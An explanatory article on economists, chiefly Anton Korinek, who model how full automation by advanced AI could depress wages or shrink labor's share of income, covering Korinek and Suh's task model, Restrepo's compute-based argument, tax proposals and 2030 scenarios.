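# Economists who expect advanced AI to disrupt work drastically

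## Who are these economists, and what do they claim?

Most economists expect artificial intelligence (AI) to change work much as earlier machines did, over decades and with new jobs replacing many of those lost. This view is called gradualism. A small group of economists studies what would happen to wages if machines could do everything people do at work. The best known of them is Anton Korinek, a professor at the University of Virginia who is on leave at the AI company Anthropic.

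Much of their work is conditional. For example, an economist can show that wages would collapse if machines did every task. Predicting whether and when machines will do so requires separate evidence.

### The terms

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) means AI that can perform all the tasks that humans can, but definitions differ on whether those tasks include physical work. In *Labor Market Challenges in the Age of AI*, the slides for a lecture in Vienna, Korinek (2024) applied the term only to cognitive tasks and added that robotics was "not far behind". OpenAI, the company that makes ChatGPT, uses the term for systems that outperform people at most economically valuable work. In *Anton Korinek*, an interview with Sablik (2025), Korinek pointed out that this definition includes physical work, so it requires advanced robots as well as clever software.

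Transformative AI is AI that changes the economy as much as the Industrial Revolution did. AGI would qualify, but so might a collection of lesser systems. Full automation means that machines can do every task in production.

Capital covers the inputs that people can produce and accumulate, such as machines, buildings and computers. AI runs on a form of capital called compute, which is computing resources measured by the number of calculations they can perform. The labor share is the fraction of national income that goes to workers. *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026) starts it at 60 percent for the United States. Wages and the labor share can change differently. If national income doubles while the labor share halves, workers earn the same amount as before.

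In a task-based model, output comes from many tasks, each done by either labor or capital. Automation moves tasks from labor to capital. The effect on wages depends heavily on the elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily one input or task can replace another. If wages rise by 10 percent relative to the cost of machines, and firms respond by using 5 percent more machinery per worker, the elasticity is 0.5. When the elasticity is below one, each input is worth more when the other is plentiful. For example, a bakery with ten ovens and one baker would pay a lot for a second baker. The baker is a bottleneck, an input that limits total output unless it also grows.

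### The lump-of-labor fallacy

Economists are trained to be suspicious of warnings that machines will take all the jobs. Such warnings can rest on the lump-of-labor fallacy, the belief that an economy contains a fixed amount of work, so that any work a machine does is lost to people. But when a machine makes cloth cheaper, customers have money left for other things, and somebody has to make those. The standard account, as given by the Economic Policy Institute, an American think tank, is that growth in other sectors can more than make up for the lost jobs, as long as total demand in the economy holds up. The historical record has so far supported this argument. Tawil (2026), in *The AI Labor Debate*, notes that by 2018 six jobs in ten belonged to professions that had emerged since 1940.

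Korinek does not dispute this history. But he told Sablik in an interview that economists have spent so long fighting a false story that they find it "difficult to pivot when the facts change". He thinks technological unemployment could become a real concern, for reasons that don't assume a fixed amount of work.

The refutation of the fallacy shows that demand for work has no ceiling, but not that people must do the work. Earlier machines left large areas of work that only humans could do, and displaced workers moved there. In the Vienna lecture, Korinek described this history as a series of bottlenecks. Land was the scarce input before the Industrial Revolution. Labor became the scarce input afterwards, because factories could produce more machines but not more workers. AI would make labor reproducible, since firms could get more of it by adding computers and robots. New kinds of work would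 still appear, but machines could do those too.

This is a good answer to the charge of fallacy, but it isn't evidence that the facts have changed yet. Korinek acknowledges this: "From big macro perspectives, you can't really see AI anywhere yet," he told Cole (2026) in *One Economist's Case for Taking AI Seriously*.

### Korinek's path

Korinek grew up in Austria, where as a teenager he taught himself to program and studied neural networks, the technology behind current AI. He worked in information technology and finance for several years before he earned his doctorate at Columbia University in 2007, according to the University of Richmond's *More About Anton Korinek*. His early research was about financial crises.

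Korinek turned to AI in 2015, when neural networks were improving faster than researchers in the 1990s had expected. He reasoned that if the brain is a very complicated neural network, artificial ones might eventually do whatever brains do. His first child, a daughter, was born that year, and he thought AI would almost certainly become very powerful within her lifetime.

In *Artificial Intelligence and Its Implications for Income Distribution and Unemployment* (2017), Korinek and Joseph Stiglitz, a Nobel laureate at Columbia, modeled what they called worker-replacing technology, a machine that substitutes perfectly for human labor. In their model, each extra unit of machine labor adds to output but also makes labor more plentiful relative to traditional capital. This lowers wages and raises the return to that capital, so income moves from workers to owners. In the long run, firms can build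 as much machine labor as they like, but the inputs they cannot reproduce limit growth, and the owners of those inputs collect the gains.

Korinek and Stiglitz nevertheless concluded that a government can compensate workers by taxing the owners of inputs in fixed supply. Such a tax doesn't discourage production, because nobody can produce more or less of these inputs. They criticized their profession for stopping at the observation that technological progress *can* make everyone better off, and wrote that economists "also have to say how we can make this happen".

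Korinek and Stiglitz also argue that if wages are free to fall, people who compete with machines may keep working for less. They saw two main ways unemployment could still arise. Employers may hold pay above the market level because workers who feel underpaid put in less effort, or jobs may vanish faster than people can find new ones. The central worry in this research is therefore what workers earn, more than how many people have jobs.

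Korinek joined the University of Virginia in 2018. A chatbot demonstration in September 2022 persuaded him that powerful general-purpose systems would arrive much sooner than he had thought. In August 2025 he launched the university's Economics of Transformative AI Initiative. Anthropic also appointed him that year to its Economic Advisory Council, a panel of ten economic thinkers, as Hendrick (2025) reported in *UVA Darden Professor to Help Assess AI's Economic Impact on New Council*. The position was unpaid. By July 2026 he was on leave from Virginia and working at Anthropic as head of Transformative AI Economic Studies, according to Buie-Moltz (2026) in *UVA Darden Professor Helps Organize National Statement on AI and the Economy*.

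It is reasonable to discount what an AI company's employee says about how much AI will matter. In Korinek's favor, he had published on the question years before Anthropic existed.

### What he believes, and how firmly

Korinek makes three claims, and he does not hold them with equal confidence.

One claim is that full automation may come soon enough to plan for. In the 2024 lecture Korinek listed three scenarios and gave each a probability above 10 percent: business as usual, with AI adding to productivity roughly as the internet did; AGI within 20 years; and AGI within three to five years. This is a weak commitment, since any one of the three could still have a probability of nearly 80 percent. By September 2025 he was leaning further toward short timelines. He told Sablik that progress might take a little longer than the leading AI companies expect, but that his "personal best guess is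 they're not too wrong" about their timelines. Agrawal, Brynjolfsson and Korinek write in their *Introduction for "The Economics of Transformative AI"* that company leaders speak of years instead of decades, and some of less than five years.

The two statements are compatible, because a person can have a best guess and still distrust it enough to prepare for something else. But the 2024 probabilities concern AGI in the cognitive sense, which would not by itself enable machines to do physical work such as fixing a roof. Full automation of the economy also requires advances in robotics. Korinek expects these to come quickly in the next few years and suspects that people underestimate them, but he has not given a probability for this forecast.

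If full automation comes, Korinek argues, wages may fall, or work may stop being people's main source of income. The lecture slides are blunter: under AGI output grows faster, "but labor loses the race". He thinks some demand for human work would last for a while because firms adopt technology slowly, customers distrust machines in certain roles, and laws protect some occupations. For the long run he listed niches such as sport, the arts, religious roles, work that depends on authentic human connection, and the oversight of AI, but he doesn't expect these to restore labor to its former importance.

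Korinek is firmest that governments should have plans ready for several scenarios, including the radical ones, and activate the right plan as the evidence comes in. This claim depends least on his others. Someone who thought AGI within five years had a one-in-ten chance could reject his best guess and still want the plans, because drawing them up takes little effort compared with the harm of being caught without them.

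### Safety nets and taxes

A plan of this kind would start with the safety net. Korinek said in a New York Times story, which the Oman Observer reprinted as *Economists once dismissed the AI job threat, but not anymore* (2026), that governments built it "to help people over transitory shocks", but that this shock might be more permanent. Unemployment insurance supports people until their next job, and retraining works only if there is a job to train for. If human labor lost most of its market value, neither would help much. Korinek has therefore called for social insurance that does not depend on work, and has proposed a "seed" version of universal basic income, which is a regular payment to everyone, employed or not.

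He is more cautious about whether governments should also try to preserve work itself. He asks people to imagine robots that can do any job for a penny a day. Someone who worked only for the sense of meaning could keep working for a penny a day, in effect as a volunteer, and would need no help from the state. The case for intervention rests on benefits of work that individuals overlook or cannot secure alone, such as the company of colleagues, which requires other people to come to work too.

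In *The future of tax policy*, Korinek and his University of Virginia colleague Lee Lockwood (2026) write that about three quarters of federal tax revenue in the United States comes from labor, so a fall in labor income would shrink revenue just as more people needed support. They propose a response in two stages.

Korinek and Lockwood would shift the tax burden from labor to consumption while humans still do most of the consuming. Their plan could include a tax on AI services that consumers buy, but not one on robots or compute, which they say would discourage the investment that makes the economy more productive. They compare such a tax to taxing steel during the Industrial Revolution. Consumption taxes take a larger share of income from poorer households, because those households spend more of what they earn. Korinek and Lockwood reply that governments can tax consumption at progressive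 rates and offset the remaining burden through transfers.

The later stage is more speculative. AI systems might run companies by themselves and reinvest nearly everything in data centers and power plants. Human consumption would then be a small part of the economy, and taxing it would raise too little. Governments might have to tax the capital that AGI systems accumulate. In their technical paper, *Public Finance in the Age of AI*, Korinek and Lockwood treat setting this tax as a harvesting problem, like deciding how much timber to cut from a growing forest. The right rate depends on how much people value income now over income later.

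The near-term advice to leave compute untaxed suits AI companies. When he published it, Korinek disclosed that he sits on Anthropic's council and that the company had no input. The advice is also conventional, since public-finance economists have long argued against taxing the inputs that businesses use.

### The others

Korinek's collaborators and colleagues do not all share his forecast. He and Don Suh wrote "Scenarios for the Transition to AGI" (2024), which models what happens to wages as machines take over every task, but the probabilities in the Vienna lecture are Korinek's own. "Economic Growth under Transformative AI", which he wrote with Phil Trammell, surveys what growth models imply if such AI arrives, without predicting that it will.

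Erik Brynjolfsson of Stanford University expects AI to have large effects, and sooner than past technologies did. "I don't think it's going to be decades this time," he said in the story carried by the Oman Observer. His forecasts are moderate by Silicon Valley standards, and he does not predict anything close to the end of work. In September 2025 he, Korinek and Ajay Agrawal of the University of Toronto held a National Bureau of Economic Research conference at Stanford on the economics of transformative AI. According to Agrawal and colleagues, the organizers asked participants to "suspend disbelief" and assume that the technology exists, so a paper in the conference volume does not show that its author expects full automation.

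Charles Jones, also of Stanford, presented a rough calculation there that spending more than 1 percent of national output a year to reduce existential risks from AI would be justified. He is Korinek's co-author on the 2026 scenarios paper, which the Anthropic Institute published. Even in its extreme scenario, AI does just under half of today's cognitive work by 2030.

Pascual Restrepo of Yale University has sat on Anthropic's Economic Advisory Council since May 2025. In *We Won't be Missed* (2025), he assumes that AGI exists and compute keeps growing, and concludes that wages stay positive while labor's share of income shrinks toward zero. He adds that some work might not be worth the compute to automate, and raises the "intriguing possibility" that much of today's work may never be automated. Fortune (2026) overstated this as an argument that most human work won't be automated.

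## Why could wages collapse as machines take over every task?

Korinek and Suh's *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI* (2024) models how automation could end the scarcity of labor that Korinek described in his Vienna lecture. In the model, wages first rise with automation and then fall, and the fall can begin well before machines can do every task.

### The model

Korinek and Suh divide work into tasks far smaller than the ones in a job description. Teaching economics, for example, involves recalling a theory, planning a lecture, producing speech, understanding a student's question and reading the faces in the room. These small tasks never change and differ only in complexity, which for AI is roughly the amount of compute needed to do them. This often doesn't match how hard people find the tasks. Adding numbers takes a computer almost no compute, while walking over rough ground takes a lot.

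In Korinek and Suh's model, machines can do every task below a certain level of complexity, and only labor can do the rest. They call this level the automation index, I, and assume that it grows exponentially, as computing power has. The share of tasks below it is Φ (phi). Labor can also do these tasks, and one unit of capital does as much in them as one unit of labor.

Firms spread their capital, K, evenly over the automated tasks and their labor, L, evenly over the others. Output, Y, is then:

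Y = A[K^((σ−1)/σ) Φ^(1/σ) + L^((σ−1)/σ) (1−Φ)^(1/σ)]^(σ/(σ−1))

Here A is overall productivity and σ (sigma) is the elasticity of substitution between tasks, which Korinek and Suh set below one.

The formula holds only while labor is scarce, meaning that each human task gets less labor than each automated task gets capital. As Φ rises, the same machines are spread over more tasks and the same workers are concentrated in fewer. The two amounts are equal when Φ = K/(K+L). Past that threshold, the human-only tasks can't use all the workers, so some do work that machines can also do, and no firm will pay them more than the machine costs. The wage, w, then equals the return on a unit of capital, R, and both equal A. Output is A(K+L).

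Every worker in this model can do every task, so workers compete for the remaining jobs and bid the wage down. If only a few people could do the last human tasks, those tasks would instead be highly paid bottlenecks. The threshold at which labor stops being scarce doesn't depend on σ, so it stays the same however hard it is to substitute other tasks for the human ones.

### A worked example

As an illustration, let A = L = 1, K = 10 and σ = 0.5. The formulas then give output Y = 1/(Φ²/10 + (1−Φ)²) and a wage of [Y(1−Φ)]².

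| Share of tasks automated (Φ) | Output | Wage | Return on a unit of capital | Labor share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.00 | 100% |
| 0.5 | 3.64 | 3.31 | 0.03 | 91% |
| 0.7 | 7.19 | 4.66 | 0.25 | 65% |
| 0.8 | 9.62 | 3.70 | 0.59 | 38% |
| 0.9 | 10.99 | 1.21 | 0.98 | 11% |
| 10/11 | 11.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 9% |

The wage peaks near Φ = 0.70 because automation has two opposing effects on it. The productivity effect raises the wage because abundant machines take over a task from scarce workers, which increases output and makes the remaining human work more valuable. The displacement effect lowers the wage because the workers who lose that task move into the remaining ones, where each extra worker adds less.

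When half of all tasks are automated (Φ = 0.5), automating one more percentage point of tasks raises the wage by about 6.5 percent through the productivity effect and lowers it by about 4 percent through displacement. At Φ = 0.8, the gain is only 4.6 percent and the loss is 10 percent. The gain is smaller because the machines are spread more thinly across tasks, and the loss is larger because displaced workers have fewer tasks to move into.

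The wage ends at 1, where it began. Before automation, a worker produced one unit unaided, and at the end an extra worker again adds only one unit. The wage was higher in between only because labor was scarce and each worker worked with ten machines. Output has grown elevenfold, and the owners of capital receive ten-elevenths of it.

The fall can be steeper. Korinek and Suh's own example also has ten units of capital but sets σ at 0.2. Wages rise until machines can do a little over 80 percent of tasks, then soon drop by about 85 percent.

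### The race between automation and capital

The table unrealistically holds the number of machines fixed. As automation advances, the return on capital rises from almost nothing to nearly 1, so people have good reason to build more machines. If K doubles to 20 when Φ = 0.9, the wage rises from 1.21 to about 3.9, because labor is scarce again. With unlimited capital, the wage would approach 100.

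Wages depend on whether automation, which makes workers less scarce, outpaces capital accumulation, which makes them scarcer. But once every task is automated (Φ = 1), the wage is 1 however many machines the economy has, because no task still requires human labor. Korinek and Suh prove that this holds regardless of how much people save.

What happens to wages therefore depends largely on whether human tasks have a maximum complexity. The brain's finite computing power suggests that they do, in which case a growing automation index eventually passes that maximum. But there may be a long tail of ever harder tasks, or of tasks that society refuses to hand over to machines. Korinek and Suh hope, in a footnote, that some of the work of writing economics papers lies far out in this tail, though they admit that this may be wishful thinking. They model both cases without choosing between them.

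For the case with an endless tail, their Proposition 7 relates wages to the share of the remaining human tasks that machines take over each year. With the paper's parameter values, there are two thresholds:

- Below 9 percent a year, faster automation means faster wage growth. At 1 percent, wages grow by 2 percent a year in the long run, and at 9 percent they grow by 18 percent.
- Between 9 and 18 percent, wages still grow, but faster automation slows them down. At 15 percent they grow by 6 percent a year.
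- Above 18 percent, capital can't keep up. Wages collapse to A and stay there.

Korinek and Suh write that the labor share tends to one in the middle range, but this seems to be a slip. Output grows by 18 percent a year there and wages grow by less, so the labor share must shrink toward zero, though workers would still be getting richer.

The 18 percent threshold is the long-run growth rate of capital when machines do nearly everything. It equals (A−ρ−δ)/η, where A is 0.5, people discount the future at ρ = 4 percent a year, machines wear out at δ = 10 percent a year, and η = 2 measures how strongly people prefer steady consumption. The lower threshold is this rate multiplied by 1−σ. The thresholds are not estimates of how much automation a real economy could absorb. If only A changed, to 0.3, they would be 4 and 8 percent.

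In the abstract of the National Bureau of Economic Research version of the paper, Korinek and Suh write that wages may rise forever if automation is slow enough, rather than if the tail of complex tasks is thick enough. The difference is mostly in wording, since a thicker tail and a slower index both reduce the share of tasks that machines take over each year. Donghyun Suh's author page on RePEc, an index of economics research, lists three working-paper versions, all from 2024, and no journal article.

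The happier cases rely on Korinek and Suh's assumption that the automation index grows at the same speed whatever happens to wages. In a blog post about the model, *Under what conditions do humans lose wage share?*, Nottingham objects that high wages are an incentive to automate. If the last human tasks paid very well, AI companies would presumably try to automate them first. An endless tail of tasks would then protect workers less than Proposition 7 suggests.

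### Four simulations

Korinek and Suh simulate four paths from the same starting point, an economy in which machines can already do 61 percent of tasks and workers receive 66 percent of income.

In the business-as-usual simulation, machines take over 1 percent of the remaining tasks each year. Output grows by about 2 percent a year and wages roughly keep pace, much as they have in rich countries over the past century.

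Korinek and Suh simulate two scenarios, in which AGI arrives after 20 years and after 5. They took these dates from a forecast that Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, made in May 2023, so the dates are assumptions, not findings. In the 20-year scenario, wages grow slightly at first and collapse before full automation. In the 5-year scenario, they collapse after about three years. Output eventually grows by 18 percent a year in both. Under the paper's formulas, the wage falls from about 1.40 at the start to 0.5 after the collapse, a drop of nearly two-thirds.

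In the fourth simulation, a burst of automation leaves a long tail of tasks to humans. Wages collapse almost as quickly as in the 5-year case. But investment continues, and by about year 9 there are enough machines to make workers scarce again, so wages start to rise. The model leaves out unemployment, debt and politics, which could complicate such a long wait for recovery.

### Resources, research and protected jobs

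Wages eventually fall even in Korinek and Suh's business-as-usual scenario if inputs in fixed supply, such as land and minerals, receive 10 percent of income. Some tasks always remain for humans in this scenario, but they are no longer enough to keep wages up. Wages peak after about 10 years, and after 25 years a worker earns no more than a unit of capital. Each new machine has fewer resources to work with, so investment falls and capital grows too slowly to keep up with automation.

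Automated research could raise wages again, because the collapsed wage equals A and AI scientists could increase A. In this version of the model, output grows ever faster and becomes infinite shortly after year 10. Korinek and Suh expect fixed resources to limit this growth eventually, but they do not model automated research and fixed resources together. In their 2026 scenarios, Korinek and colleagues find that AI's contribution to research adds well under 1 percent to labor productivity by 2030, because physical tasks hold research back. They call this a likely lower bound, since they leave out some ways research could speed up automation.

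Society could also reserve some jobs for people. Korinek and Suh call these "nostalgic jobs" and suggest priests, judges and lawmakers. Enough of these jobs would keep labor scarce and let wages grow even after machines could do everything. But the arrangement might not last. If AI judges were demonstrably fairer than human judges, for example, it would be hard to justify keeping the human ones.

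Or a government could slow automation down. In the 20-year simulation, a planner who cares only about wage growth would leave automation alone until year 14 and then hold it to 9 percent of the remaining tasks a year. Wages would keep growing exponentially. The economy would lose little output at first, but eventually it would give up almost all of the output it could have had. At that point it would surely be better to automate and share the proceeds, if the machines' owners could be made to share them.

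Korinek and Suh also drop the assumption that all workers are alike. If people differ in the hardest task they can do, automation overtakes them one after another. A shrinking group of highly skilled workers then earns more and more, while everyone else is paid what it would cost to use a machine instead.

### Perfect substitutes, adopted at once

Wages collapse so completely in the model partly because it assumes that a unit of capital matches a unit of labor equally well in every automated task. Real machines are much better at some tasks than others. If the model allowed for this, workers past the threshold would move to the tasks where machines had the smallest advantage, and their pay would settle somewhat above A. The cost of a machine in those tasks would still cap the wage. Restrepo sets the problem up differently and gets a different result for the level of wages.

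Firms in the model also start using machines as soon as the automation index passes a task. Korinek and Suh relax this assumption in one extension, where each task needs its own specialized capital. After a sudden advance in AI, people keep doing the newly automatable tasks until firms have built enough compute. Wages fall as firms add compute, then recover once it has replaced everyone in those tasks and labor is scarce in the rest. The time needed to build compute delays the effect on wages, but doesn't prevent their collapse if automation eventually covers every task.

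The newer model by Korinek and colleagues also separates how much AI is used from how much it can do. In the middle of its three scenarios, AI can affect 30 percent of tasks by 2030, but firms and workers use it for only 40 percent of the work within those tasks. Capital also expands slowly. The average wage in that scenario is 1.9 percent higher in 2030 than it would have been without AI. If capital had fully adjusted, the gain would have been about 5.5 percent.

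In this newer model, automation lowers the average wage only if capital expands very slowly and the machines save little money on each task they take over. In all three scenarios, capital expands too quickly and the machines save too much for that to happen. The average wage rises even in the extreme scenario, although pay in office and professional jobs ends up 11.5 percent lower than it would be without AI. This is consistent with the wage collapse in the 2024 paper because the scenarios end in 2030, with people still doing the physical work.

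### Do new jobs contain new tasks?

Many economists would first attack the assumption that the list of tasks never changes, since many of today's professions are new. Between 2011 and 2023, 18 percent of American workers held jobs introduced since 1970, according to *What makes new work different from more work?* (2026), a summary by MIT's Stone Center of a paper with the same title by Autor, Chin and colleagues (2026). They find that new work requires new expertise, which pays well because it is scarce, and they regard new work as a counterweight to automation. If such work keeps appearing, Φ might never reach 1.

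Korinek and Suh reply that new jobs are made up of small tasks that people already did. Their example is prompt engineering, which means writing instructions for AI systems. A prompt engineer defines a desired output, writes a prompt, reads the result, evaluates it and decides whether to try again. People did all of this long before chatbots existed. On this view, innovation "merely recombines atomistic tasks in novel ways", which supports Korinek's claim that machines could do the new jobs too.

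*The Rebundling of Freelance Work in the AI Age* (Chin, Kala and colleagues, 2026), a study by researchers at OpenAI and the freelance marketplace Upwork, provides some evidence of recombination. AI-related postings more often combine tasks that clients seldom paired before generative AI, and their fixed-price budgets are about 52 percent higher than those of other postings in the same line of work and month. So recombined work can be valuable, at least while people are needed to do it.

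The reply is convincing about the distant case in which machines can do everything a brain does. It also fits the historical evidence, since a new occupation can require new expertise without requiring any new mental function. But it overlooks the possibility that a machine might manage each step of prompt engineering separately and still be poor at the job, because judging a result takes knowledge that somebody first has to acquire. If people acquire that knowledge sooner than machines do, new work could support wages for decades, even if machines eventually learn all of it.

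The outcome then depends on how quickly AI can learn a new job. According to *Remote Labor Index* (2025), a paper that introduces a test of AI on remote work, an AI that could do all current remote work would probably have general skills, unlike a calculator, and could take on new jobs as they appeared. This is plausible, but it describes an AI that has already mastered today's remote jobs and doesn't show how fast a less capable system would catch up.

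The 2024 model assumed that no new human tasks would appear as machines took over existing ones. In the 2026 scenarios, Korinek and colleagues make that assumption only in the extreme case. In the modest scenario, 0.5 new human tasks appear for each one that machines take over, in line with an earlier estimate by Restrepo and the economist Daron Acemoglu. In the middle scenario, the figure is 0.25.

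## Would workers be poorer, or only receive a smaller share?

Economists who take full automation seriously are divided on whether it would make workers poorer. Korinek and Suh find that wages collapse. In *We Won't be Missed*, Restrepo finds that workers as a group earn at least as much as they did before AGI, even though nearly all income goes to the owners of computers. Much of the disagreement comes from their different starting points.

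### Wages set by compute

In Restrepo's model, computers can do every kind of work that people do, but each kind takes a certain amount of compute, which for physical work includes the energy needed. The economy's compute is finite at any moment but grows without limit.

Some work is a bottleneck, meaning that unless the economy gets more of it, growth stops or the price of that work rises without limit. Restrepo's suggested examples are food, energy, logistics, science and national security. Other work is supplementary, meaning that the economy can keep growing with a fixed amount of it. His examples include hospitality, crafts, literature and the work of judges.

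Firms eventually automate all the bottleneck work. If they left farming to people and used compute for everything else, the supply of other goods would grow while the supply of food stood still. Food would become so expensive that firms would profit from moving compute into farming. Supplementary work may stay with people, because its price never rises enough to justify using compute for it.

Before this point, people and computers depend on each other, so more computers make each worker more valuable. Afterwards, a worker simply adds to output what the equivalent compute would have added. If all work is a bottleneck, output is:

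Y = A(Q + H)

Here Q is the economy's compute, H is the compute needed to replicate all its workers, and A is the output from one more unit of compute. Suppose replicating an hour of a nurse's work takes 10 units of compute, each of which could produce $4 of output elsewhere. The nurse then earns $40 an hour. A hospital would not pay more, because it could use compute instead, and competition among employers would keep the wage from falling below $40. Firms leave some supplementary work unautomated because the people who do it earn less than it would cost to replicate them.

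As compute (Q) grows and human labor (H) does not, labor's share of income, H/(Q + H), approaches zero. But the wage does not fall, because the extra compute spreads across all the bottlenecks and each unit stays as productive as before.

### The comparative-advantage objection

The usual objection to this comes from David Ricardo's theory of trade. Even a country that is better at producing everything gains by specializing in what it does best and buying the rest from others. By the same reasoning, AI should focus on the work where its advantage is greatest and leave the rest to people, whose work would stay scarce and valuable.

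Restrepo replies that full specialization cannot last when one trading partner keeps growing. If people alone did some of the bottleneck work, that work would hold back everything AI produced. Ricardo's example implies that at least one of the two countries specializes, but not that both do. When one country is much larger, it makes both goods, and its costs set their relative price.

People in the model still specialize, moving to the work that saves the most compute, where they have a comparative advantage. This principle explains why people could still find work, but it does not guarantee that the work would pay well.

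### Two starting points

To show that workers as a group gain, Restrepo imagines that some of them move to a zone without AGI, where they produce things the old way and earn what people earned before AGI. In a competitive economy, this move cannot raise total output, so these workers must already add at least as much where they are as they would in the zone. Total wages are therefore no lower than before AGI.

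The argument works if workers need nothing from the rest of the economy. That is true in Restrepo's starting economy, because it has no compute and labor is the only input, but today's workers use many machines.

In a worked example from Korinek and Suh's model, a worker with ten machines produces 7.19 and earns 4.66 when machines do 70 percent of tasks. After full automation, each machine earns 1. Workers who wanted to go back to the old way of producing would have to pay 10 for their machines, which is more than their entire output. Because going back would lose money, the wage falls to 1.

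But workers in that example also earned 1 before any automation, so the two models give nearly the same result for where wages end up. Restrepo measures the change from an economy without compute, while Korinek and Suh measure it from one that is already partly automated and rich in capital. Workers today are much closer to the second starting point.

Thompson, Lashkari and Maghzian (2025) make the same criticism in *Discussion*, their comments on Restrepo's paper. They say it is unclear whether workers would gain from a move from today's partial automation to full automation. They add that wages have tended to fall when machines took over the most expert parts of a job. They also doubt that workers would keep receiving the value of what they produce if AI companies' shareholders gained overwhelming political power.

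Restrepo's account of the transition also allows for losses. If a shortage of compute delays automation, total wages rise steadily, although particular skills lose value for a while. If compute is plentiful and firms are waiting for better algorithms, wages can drop suddenly. When AI takes over workers' last remaining task, they lose the premium they earned for being the only ones who could do it. Korinek and Suh's baseline model is closer to this second case, since its firms automate each task as soon as they can.

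Land and minerals are another problem for the argument, because people in the AGI-free zone would need both and would have to outbid the AI economy for them. Restrepo accepts that his result can fail in this case, but expects AGI to help expand the supply of things like energy. He also argues that the combined total of wages and returns to land and other scarce inputs would still rise. But wages alone could fall even if that total rose, which would leave workers who own no land poorer.

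### How distant is the limit?

Restrepo cites estimates that a human brain performs between 10^16 and 10^18 operations per second, and that all the world's computers together can perform about 10^21. At the lower brain estimate, those computers have the combined computing power of only 100,000 brains.

Replicating 8 billion people would take 8 × 10^25 operations per second. The formula H/(Q + H), where H is that requirement and Q is the computing power available, caps the labor share. With 10^21 operations per second available, the cap is almost 100 percent, so it is effectively no constraint. With 10^28 available, the cap would be 0.8 percent, or 44 percent using the higher brain estimate.

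Computing capacity would have to grow ten-million-fold to get from 10^21 to 10^28. It grew a thousandfold between 1980 and 2007, and at that pace the increase would take about 63 years. AI investment could greatly shorten that, and better algorithms could reduce the compute needed to replicate a person. The labor share can also fall a long way before it reaches this cap.

Thompson and colleagues doubt that compute will keep growing as it has. Yearly improvement in microprocessor performance per dollar slowed from 48 percent in 1994–2004 to 8 percent in 2008–2013. These figures predate the boom in specialized AI chips, which have kept improving for longer, although Thompson and colleagues think these chips face the same physical limits. They also report that better algorithms improved language models between 2014 and 2023 as much as a 22,000-fold increase in compute would have, which makes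 slower chips look less important.

*Will AI Prove Piketty Right?*, an essay about capital's share of income, points out that capital can outgrow labor forever only if people also keep finding it worthwhile to invest. Its return must always exceed depreciation plus what savers require for waiting, an assumption the essay calls extreme. The condition holds easily in Korinek and Suh's simulations, but they chose both the return of 50 percent a year and the requirement of 14 percent.

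Thompson and colleagues also question whether compute can replace people in everything. Spectators, for example, watch athletes because the athletes are human. Such exceptions could matter more for wages than for growth, since output can keep expanding as long as AI can do enough tasks. As people get richer, they spend a larger share of their income on services such as health care, education and entertainment, a shift that Restrepo's assumption of constant returns rules out. If people wanted humans to provide these services, labor might keep a larger share of income than in his model.

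### Three scenarios for 2030

*Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI*, which Korinek and colleagues published in September 2026, deals with a much nearer date. They divide workers into those in cognitive occupations, which are exposed to AI, and those in all other occupations, such as construction and food preparation, which are not. Cognitive occupations, such as management, professional, sales and office jobs, employ 62 percent of workers.

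A scenario depends mainly on how many tasks AI can affect, how widely people use it for those tasks, how much it raises productivity, and how often it replaces workers instead of helping them. It also depends on how many new human tasks appear and how hard it is to change occupation. In the extreme scenario, a displaced cognitive worker's search for a job outside the cognitive group is only 4 percent as effective as a search within it, compared with 17 percent in normal times.

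Korinek and colleagues attach no probabilities to the scenarios. The table shows the main inputs and results for the start of 2030. Percentages with a plus or minus sign are relative to an economy without AI.

| | Modest | Substantial | Extreme |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of all work done with AI | 4% | 12% | 30% |
| Productivity gain on that work | 35% | 57% | 123% |
| Share of AI use that replaces workers | 50% | 75% | 90% |
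| GDP | +1.6% | +8.3% | +32.4% |
| Labor share | 59.4% | 56.1% | 45.2% |
| Cognitive wages | +0.4% | −0.3% | −11.5% |
| Other wages | +1.1% | +5.9% | +33.6% |
| Total labor income | +0.6% | +1.4% | +0.5% |
| Total capital income | +3.1% | +18.9% | +81.4% |
| Unemployment | 3.9% | 4.6% | 11.9% |

Wages outside office work rise because people in a richer economy demand more building, cooking and repair work, which AI does not make easier, and because displaced office workers are slow to move into those jobs. If everyone could switch freely, both groups would earn the same.

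The split between lower pay and unemployment depends on how quickly cognitive workers' wages adjust. Korinek and colleagues assume that half the gap between the actual wage and the wage that would clear the market closes each year. Under that assumption, 17.9 percent of cognitive workers are unemployed in the extreme scenario. If wages adjusted at once, 2.6 percent would be unemployed, but cognitive workers' pay would be 42 percent lower than without AI.

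If the supply of capital responded only a third as strongly to higher returns as the paper assumes, the average wage in the extreme scenario would be 9.2 percent lower than without AI, instead of 9.7 percent higher.

The scenarios diverge almost entirely after 2027. They share a starting point in mid-2026, when AI could affect about 14 percent of tasks and people used it for about a tenth of the work within those tasks. Current economic data therefore can't show which path the economy is on.

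Korinek and colleagues also asked 10,980 American adults in August 2026 what they expected from AI. Fifty-two percent expected that by 2030 it could run a small online business without employees. Thirty-nine percent expected it to make Nobel-level scientific discoveries by 2030, while 40 percent said it never would. About 30 percent thought AI would save no time even on tasks that suited it.

The authors ran the model separately for each of the 3,259 people who answered every required question. The median result was close to the substantial scenario, with GDP 8.6 percent higher and unemployment at 4.6 percent. This is partly because the authors used that scenario's values for the inputs they had not asked about.

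### The same total, divided differently

As Korinek and colleagues point out, AI barely changes workers' total income in the extreme scenario. Workers receive 45.2 percent of GDP instead of 60 percent, but GDP is 32.4 percent larger (0.452 × 1.324 ≈ 0.60).

The economist Alex Tabarrok (2026), in *AI, Redistribution, and the Size of the Pie*, considers this distinction central. *How Much Redistribution Will AI Require?* (2026), a Marginal Revolution blog post summarizing his paper, calculates how far labor's share of income could fall over ten years without lowering total labor income. If the economy grew by 5 percent a year instead of 2, the share could fall from 60 to about 45 percent. With 10 percent growth, it could fall to 28 percent.

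The arithmetic is right, but it depends on strong growth. Workers fare worst if AI replaces many of them without adding much to output. Korinek and colleagues construct such a case by combining the substantial scenario's technology with the extreme scenario's disruption and a slow response of capital. In that case, GDP is 7.2 percent higher than without AI, but compensating cognitive workers would use up 84 percent of the gain.

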